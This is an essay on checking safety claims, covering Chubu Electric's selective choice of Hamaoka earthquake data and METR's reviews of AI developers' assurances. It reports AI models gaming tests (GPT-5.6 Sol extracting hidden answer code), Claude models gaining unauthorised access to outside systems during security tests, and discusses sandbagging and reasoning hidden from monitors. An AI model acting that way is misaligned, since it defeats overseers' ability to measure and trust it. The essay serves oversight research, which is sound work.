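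Engineers tend to rate the likelihood of fuel leaks from past incidents, so Yuan and Kelly's question about the source of historical data also applies here. A leak gets into the data only if someone notices it, reports it and describes it in a way that an analyst can find years later. If reports are missing, leaks look rarer than they are, and a rating such as "improbable" is partly a result of leaks that nobody reported. This version of the Nimrod entered service in 1979, so a complete count would have had to cover more than 25 years of reports. The government seems to have recognised the issue, because it asked Haddon-Cave to examine responses to earlier incidents that might have highlighted the risk, according to the terms of reference in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE had left H73 unclassified, so anyone who later saw a rating for it needed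 to ask who had supplied the rating, which reports they had counted and over what years.

Annotation could have helped more with the Nimrod than with the rocket. If every hazard in the safety case had carried its status and the name of whoever last changed it, a simple program could have printed the number of open hazards next to the signature line. But the labels already existed and didn't prevent the sign-off, so I wouldn't expect more labels to help unless someone had a duty to read them.

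### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake data

Before a Japanese nuclear plant can restart, its operator and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) have to agree on the strongest earthquake shaking the plant must withstand. Chubu Electric applied for reviews of two reactors at its Hamaoka plant in 2014 and 2015. The plant stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and the company had shut it down at the government's request after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

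Chubu simulated large earthquakes by adding up many small ones. The calculation uses random numbers, for example to set where each patch of a fault sends out its waves, so every run gives a different result. Chubu told the NRA that it made 20 runs for each case and used the wave closest to their average, the "representative wave". Chubu Electric (中部電力)'s report of 31 March 2026, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書*, describes two other methods.

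| | Where the 20 waves came from | How Chubu chose the representative wave |
|---|---|---|
| What Chubu told the NRA | 20 runs with different random numbers | It took the wave closest to the average |
| Method 1, from 2012 or earlier | One of many sets of 20, for example 100 sets | It found the wave closest to the average in every set, then picked the set it preferred |
| Method 2, from 2018 | A pool of waves, for example 2,000 | It picked the wave first, then chose 19 others that made this wave the closest to the average |

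With all three methods, the regulator receives 20 waves and a representative wave that is the closest to their average. An assessor who recalculated the average would have confirmed this every time. The false part was the account of where the 20 waves came from. Similarly, all 400 results in Test report 17 can be correct while twelve runs are missing.

If a company keeps the mildest of 100 sets, another set generated without such selection has only about a 1% chance of being milder. Chubu's selection was more complicated. Under one version of Method 2, staff put all the waves into a spreadsheet and extracted those that stayed within a design limit the company had derived in another way. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu sometimes chose from nearly 30,000 data points. In March, Chubu could not yet say what a proper selection would have given, so the size of any underestimate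 was unknown.

Chubu began using Method 2 after the NRA asked it in May 2018 to consider a fault close to the site and to assume that earthquakes could start at a shallower depth. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, guesses that Chubu wanted to keep the design basis ground motion from greatly exceeding 1,200 gal, a horizontal acceleration about 1.2 times that of gravity. The NRA broadly approved that figure in 2023.

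Many people were in a position to know that the documents for the NRA did not describe the real method. The contractor that ran the calculations noted in some of its reports that waves had been swapped. Colleagues inside Chubu's nuclear civil engineering department objected to the documents repeatedly from August 2018, but nobody corrected them. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021. They had also made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over delays, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* (2026).

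Chubu had internal checks too. A quality assurance officer compared the documents with the evidence behind them, and from June 2018 an in-house expert from outside the seismic team checked whether the documents included the necessary evidence. Neither check led the company to correct its account. The seismic team reviewed its choice of waves in a small group without recording its reasons, and gave the contractor detailed instructions in meetings and emails.

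### How the NRA found out

Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that the NRA learned of the selection from a whistleblower in February 2025. The NRA contacted Chubu on 15 May. After their first meeting, staff told the company's president that they could explain everything technically. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the originals of the contractor's reports and for documents showing what Chubu had told the contractor to do. Less than four weeks later, the department admitted to Chubu's compliance office that it could not reasonably explain the contents of the contractor's reports. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

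One request for original documents achieved more than five months of explanations. This is good evidence for asking to see records, though the NRA had an advantage over an ordinary assessor because it knew from the tip what to look for.

When Chubu presented its method at a review meeting in January 2019, the NRA could reasonably have asked how many waves the company had generated and requested the contractor's report. It had the authority to do both. Kamisawa argues that the regulator should at least have checked the supporting data and how the company produced them. Requesting the report matters more, because Chubu might have given a false answer about the number of waves.

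Even the contractor's reports would have exposed only part of the problem. Chubu found evidence of Method 1 in at least 105 of 225 cases. Staff said in interviews that they had used Method 2 in 80 cases, but the reports confirmed only three of these. For 77 cases, the reports did not show whether Chubu had used either method. An annotation linking each representative wave to the contractor's report would therefore have done much more to expose Method 1 than Method 2.

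The NRA could have taken a better precaution by choosing the random numbers before the calculations began. Chubu would then have had only one set of 20 waves to submit, and anyone with the same program and inputs could have reproduced it. The company could still have adjusted other inputs, but those are easier to see in the documents.

An outside investigation raised the count of affected cases. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a committee of external lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases. The committee could not judge the other 17 because too few documents survived.

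Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that the NRA's own inspection found the misconduct had continued after its investigation started. Chubu had also overwritten data. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up. A cryptographic hash of each file, stored outside the company, would have exposed the overwriting.

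### The regulator's response so far

The NRA suspended its review of the two reactors, and Yamanaka said in January that the review would have to start over (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped*, 2026). On 14 January the NRA ordered Chubu to report on the facts, and on 26 January it began its inspection. It also warned 14 other nuclear operators and research bodies about the case, in a meeting that lasted ten minutes, according to the log in *被規制者との面談について* by the NRA (原子力規制委員会).

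Chubu decided in September to withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. In November it sent the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). The NRA had not announced a penalty by the start of December. 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, writes that Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported on 1 December that the NRA's secretariat had rated the case at the most serious of four levels, and that a penalty is likely by the end of the year.

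It is less clear how the NRA will check the next operator's calculations. On 24 November an opposition member of parliament, Kotaro Tatsumi, asked it to run its own analyses to prevent a repeat. The NRA declined, according to the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗, in *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026). Repeating even a few calculations would make this kind of selection riskier, if the operator couldn't predict which ones.

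Chubu has searched its other work for similar cases. By March it had compared about 44,000 pages of documents for one reactor's review with the evidence behind them, and had read about 78,000 pages of evidence for signs of improper instructions to contractors. It had found no similar case, but the seismic hazard work was unfinished and a second group still had to repeat the comparison. The company acknowledged that this search can't detect misconduct that left no trace in the technical documents. This is a serious limitation, because few uses of Method 2 left a trace.

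### Why case reports give no rate of false records

These three cases are known because two satellites and an aircraft were lost and a whistleblower contacted the NRA. A false certificate for a part that never breaks will probably never be discovered, and true certificates don't lead to inquiry reports. The cases therefore can't show how common false records are. Even for Sapa, which issued "thousands" of false certificates, we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many it issued in total.

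The proportions of different faults in these cases are also unreliable, as they are in the FDA's enforcement records. All three cases involved some degree of deception, but that doesn't show that deception is more common than honest mistakes.

The missing question is easier to think of in hindsight. Anyone who knows about Method 1 will ask how many sets of waves there were, but a reviewer in 2019 had no particular reason to choose that question over hundreds of others. Reading the 44,000 pages for one Hamaoka reactor at two minutes a page would take about 183 eight-hour days, before opening any of the evidence. We also cannot know what the answer would have been. The people at BAE who gave a misleading impression of their work might have given a misleading answer as well.

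Cases like these are better at showing that a particular failure is possible and which checks it can get past, since neither requires a large sample. Hamaoka shows that a recalculation can succeed on selected data, and the Nimrod shows that an independent adviser can fail to add an independent check.

Estimating how often records are wrong would require checking records that nobody has a reason to suspect. Something close to this has started around the Hamaoka nuclear plant. Shizuoka prefecture used to assume Chubu's radiation measurements were correct when it compiled its monitoring results, according to 浜岡原子力発電所周辺環境安全連絡会's *浜岡原子力発電所周辺環境放射能調査について* (2026). Since January 2026, officials have been checking the records from sampling to final report, and the prefecture has been remeasuring some of Chubu's samples. If officials picked 100 measurements at random and all of them were correct, they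 could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the measurements were wrong. That figure would apply only to Chubu's radiation measurements and, if the checks covered only recent ones, only to a period when the company knew it was being watched.

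## How outside reviewers check AI developers' statements

Officials in Shizuoka can measure one of Chubu's samples again. An outside evaluator can likewise repeat the tests of an AI model, but not its training, which happens inside the developer's company. The evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's account of what happened in training.

Much of the public record of attempts to check AI developers' statements comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR publishes notes on what a company told it, what it could verify and how much control the company had over the text.

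### What a test score leaves open

METR runs its own tests, so it can know the scores without a test lead's summary. But it normally reaches a model through an API, which lets it send requests and receive replies while the model runs on the company's computers. From a low score alone, METR couldn't tell whether the model can't do the tasks, training taught the model to hold back, or METR lacks a tool that the company's own engineers use to get better results.

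Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. How much the reasoning reveals depends on how the model was trained. If a company rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Such rewards are called training pressure on the reasoning, and only the company can know how much it applied.

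METR lists 15 published evaluations since March 2023. Three of them, all of Chinese models, had no company involvement, so METR had no assurances from the developers.

### The GPT-5 checklist and its successor

In August 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 with a new "assurance checklist". METR listed the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI to confirm them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. How much more confident METR should have been depends on how often a developer would confirm a false assumption, which nobody has measured.

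Three months later, in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed each assumption next to a summary of what OpenAI had asserted about it. The last column below is an interpretation of how the two differ.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted | What the assertion leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. There was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | Indirect pressure |
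| There is no reason to expect a large jump in sandbagging or tampering | The measured capabilities fit the growth in training compute. There is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | The statement about reasoning concerns GPT-5, not the model under test |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts the core results. OpenAI has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Evidence that nobody looked for |
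| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | What counts as "critical" and as "some" |
| METR's assumptions for its forecast are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information related to them | Whether the information supported them |

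The mention of GPT-5 may be a slip in the summary or an answer left over from August. Either way, it is the same problem as with the pump's builds 41 and 42, and readers can notice it only because METR printed the two columns together.

METR states that it assumed OpenAI's assertions were true and did not independently verify them, but it had some evidence of its own. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task (timed by how long people take) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fits the long-run trend. A model hiding a large leap in ability would have had to score near the trend line by chance or deliberately. METR also read the model's reasoning and found no evidence of sandbagging, but that check is only as reliable as OpenAI's statement about training pressure, so the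 check and the statement shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Ten assumptions about Claude

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let METR look further. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of aims nobody intended, was very low but not fully negligible. The report is close to a safety case, with claims, evidence and a stated scope. Anthropic released it with an internal review and METR's outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

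METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. It received an unredacted draft, a draft of the internal review and sample data from earlier assessments. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of ten assumptions.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What an outsider could check alone, roughly |
|---|---|
| No training silently reduced a relevant capability | Very little |
| The model has no surprising feature that METR hasn't heard about | Very little |
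| The model doesn't do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next | Very little |
| There is no known reason for its reasoning to look misleadingly clear, faithful or innocent | Oddities in the text |
| Nobody observed the model sandbagging at any point in training | The finished model, but not earlier versions |
| There is no known reason why test results would be particularly misleading | Some of it, with different tests |
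| Anthropic has shared everything else its researchers would consider essential for an upper limit on dangerous capabilities | Nothing |
| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | Published scores, for comparison |
| The model has no known capabilities that need tools or settings METR lacks | Very little |
| METR sees the raw reasoning and not a summary | The style of the text |

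Half of these items are about what Anthropic knew or had noticed. A company can truthfully confirm that it has observed no sandbagging even if nobody looked for it. METR partly addressed this by adding a condition that monitoring which ought to have detected sandbagging was running during training. The other "no known reason" items have no such condition.

### How "negligible" changed

The fourth assumption included several narrower ones, one of which was that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. In its first response, Anthropic indicated that training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible.

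METR then asked for more detail on five matters, including this one. In response, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The correction also affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn not to write down misaligned aims at all, and thought this especially plausible if training had pushed in that direction. Anthropic's answers now indicated that it had, to a limited extent. METR classed this as a significant issue, one of three in its final review. It still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the model's abilities were limited and earlier models had caused no such trouble.

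Anthropic, not METR, found the error, when somebody had to explain how the company knew. A checklist of yes-or-no answers would have left the claim at "negligible", which no one could check because it came with no threshold. Reviewers learn more by asking which training runs were involved, what share of training they made up and who looked. Anthropic probably made an honest mistake, since a company that wanted to mislead METR had no need to investigate further or to report what it found. The episode is therefore good evidence that follow-up questions catch honest errors, but very little evidence of how well they would work against a dishonest developer. The designers of the process acknowledged that it would not be robust to a developer who tried to game it.

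Anthropic later published information about grading pressure on models' reasoning in its documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentator's review, the company's August 2026 risk report also has a section on exposing the models' reasoning to a good deal of this pressure.

### The interview that METR completed

After reading the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Courts also question witnesses separately. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal messaging system for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately.

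By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's beliefs and the company's answers. One interview can't establish much, because the ten assumptions cover training, computation, testing and access, and few employees would know about all of them first-hand. Somebody who works on testing might sincerely believe that the pressure on the reasoning was negligible because a colleague had told them so, in which case they would only have repeated the company's answer.

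METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. This is a sensible check, but it leaves fewer employees to interview who haven't seen the answers. An evaluator who wants to use both methods should do the interviews first.

Employees can also object through a whistleblowing channel. METR asked whether anyone had used it to raise concerns about the risk report or anything the report depended on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its own safety policy related to sabotage risks. The answer is slightly narrower than the question, and it too is the company's own statement.

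### Compute estimates that nobody outside could verify

One argument for low risk was that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap beyond the previous model. This argument rested partly on an estimate of "effective compute", the amount of computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic first gave METR a little information about its method. Later it explained how it estimated the gains from better algorithms, and said whether the model's final score on a coding test agreed with extrapolations from early in training. METR could not directly verify the estimates.

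Anthropic also removed these estimates from the public version, along with some details about Opus 4.1. METR judged the removal appropriate and considered these the only redactions material to its assessment. The public therefore has to rely on METR's statement that Anthropic supplied the estimates, and on Anthropic for their accuracy. METR's own measurements of the model's time horizon partly substitute for the estimates, because they don't depend on Anthropic's calculation.

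Anthropic has not published its answers to the checklist, and the public knows little of substance about them except that one changed. The final review listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 minor and six significant ones in an earlier version. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections between the two versions, but readers can't see what most of those objections were.

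### Two reviews in spring 2026

METR handled this better the next year by publishing two versions of each review. One covered the company's report as METR first received it, and the other took expected corrections into account.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a version that included five passages cut from the public text, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

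METR's May review was harsher. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

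The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would tick the same box as one who put it at zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level, and another heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

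Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the summary counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and that one did not answer directly.

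A staff survey is openly testimony, and it shares many of the problems in the pump example. The missing answer resembles the runs that the test lead left out. METR caught the omission because Anthropic supplied the details behind the total. METR saw only summaries of the five conversations, so it could say that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the employees, but it could not rule such pressure out.

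METR treated the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It may deserve more weight, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied more risk, though contacting all 16 would have taken eleven more messages. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. Such evidence is valuable because it doesn't come through Anthropic, but it is unavailable to anyone who has to decide before a model's release.

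### Four companies and a questionnaire

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the companies' internal use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small operation of their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

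Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used AI. METR also asked the companies to respond to key claims in a questionnaire. The evidence listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes statements that the companies did not intentionally train the models' reasoning to look legible. The word "intentionally" matters, given the episode with "negligible". As far as anyone knows, Anthropic had not set out to conceal anything in 2025, but it still found pressure that it had first dismissed.

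A company could leave METR's exercise for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. METR wrote a private report for each participant before that approval, so it seems that a company could have read an unfavourable report about itself and then withdrawn to stay out of the public one. Readers therefore can't know whether any companies started the exercise besides the four that stayed.

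METR is unusually open about other compromises. Its reliance on good working relationships with the companies made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

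### When the evaluator's own measurement fails

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without its usual restrictions, and updated answers to the questionnaire.

METR's own measurement went badly, because the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

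| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the standard method | About 11 hours |
| Discard those attempts | About 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond others on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR had started with evidence it gathered itself and ended up relying more on the developer's. This was reasonable, and METR disclosed it plainly, but a reader who saw only the phrase "independent evaluation" would probably assume that METR had relied more on its own evidence.

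OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved. A company has little to gain by inventing such reports, so they are more believable than its reassurances, but they don't show that OpenAI disclosed every incident.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The longest review so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees to it. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the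 team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Fifteen interviews are much better than one, although the subject was now the pace of research rather than a list of assurances.

METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so it could compare what the company had written for different readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading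 indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence agrees with the central estimate but omits Anthropic's view that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of the same exercise. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed METR's early warning threshold.

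That summer, a request for records led Anthropic to find a larger omission. On 30 July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

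As with "negligible", METR didn't have to find anything. The developer's staff noticed the gap because they had to hand over the actual records rather than a count. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose clean record in public use had reassured METR in March. It happened during testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it shows that "no known incidents" can remain true for a long time because no one has done a complete search.

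### Who controls the published text

METR often sees confidential material, so companies want to read its reports before publication. The terms have varied a good deal.

| Exercise | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's 2025 report | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic made no modifications |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text | METR published its summary of OpenAI's assurances |
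| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | No redactions |
| METR on four companies, spring 2026 | Approval of non-public information about them, but not of the public report | METR sent a draft a week ahead and made minor edits |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval of the text, and a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information | METR reports no change to its conclusions |
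| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report | Redaction, and a veto | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic | Redaction of non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had happened and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The sixth row refers to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, under terms agreed before the October announcement.

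A company's power to block publication can affect a review even if the company never uses it. METR had an informal understanding with both companies that they were checking for confidential information, not approving its conclusions, and it says it never changed a conclusion because of these checks. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start, and then neither party would have a changed conclusion to report. METR warns that the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation should not be taken for "robust formal oversight".

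The review in the last row had better terms but a worse result for readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its redactions as aimed at information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable motive when the evidence concerns ways of speeding up AI research, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge whether METR interpreted the evidence well. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. It did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are.

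Ajeya Cotra took part in METR's investigations but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. In her view, if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, others can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to hire friendly ones.

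Cotra also doubts that verification should come first. She thinks that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute, and that investigators would do better to produce new evidence about the risk. The word "negligible" is an example of this imprecision. But METR's checklist turned a broad claim of safety into ten statements specific enough that questioning exposed a problem with one of them, which suggests that verifying claims and producing new evidence can help each other.

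### Access that a company can withdraw

METR doesn't accept payment for these assessments, so it avoids the conflict of interest of a testing laboratory paid by a client that wants to pass. It does accept access to models and free use of them, which it needs for most of this work. Like a financial auditor, METR can decline to give an opinion, but no law requires a company to get METR's opinion before releasing a model.

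Voluntary access also distorts the record. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026 and none of any other company's, so nearly all the errors described here are Anthropic's. One would expect this if Anthropic let reviewers see more, and it is no reason to think that other companies' statements are more accurate.

Several proposals would make the checks more regular. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how rigorous an audit was. Level 1 covers audits of limited duration, and level 4 requires continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Nothing METR has done so far comes close to level 4. A similar label would be useful on safety cases, because "independently reviewed" can mean that reviewers spent eleven weeks working inside the company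 or an afternoon reading the company's own report.

Other proposals cover what developers and evaluators should document. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out a standard for what a company's model report should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends what evaluators should document for different kinds of claim. For a claim that safeguards hold up, this includes the configuration tested and the effort allowed. OpenAI also warns that a standard harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can understate what the model can do. Good records would let a reader see which set-up the evaluator used, but only the developer can say whether it has a better one in-house.

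Outside auditors are about to become more common. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. How much the audits can establish will depend largely on the contracts, especially on whether auditors may choose which employees to interview, see original records and tell the public when a company refuses.
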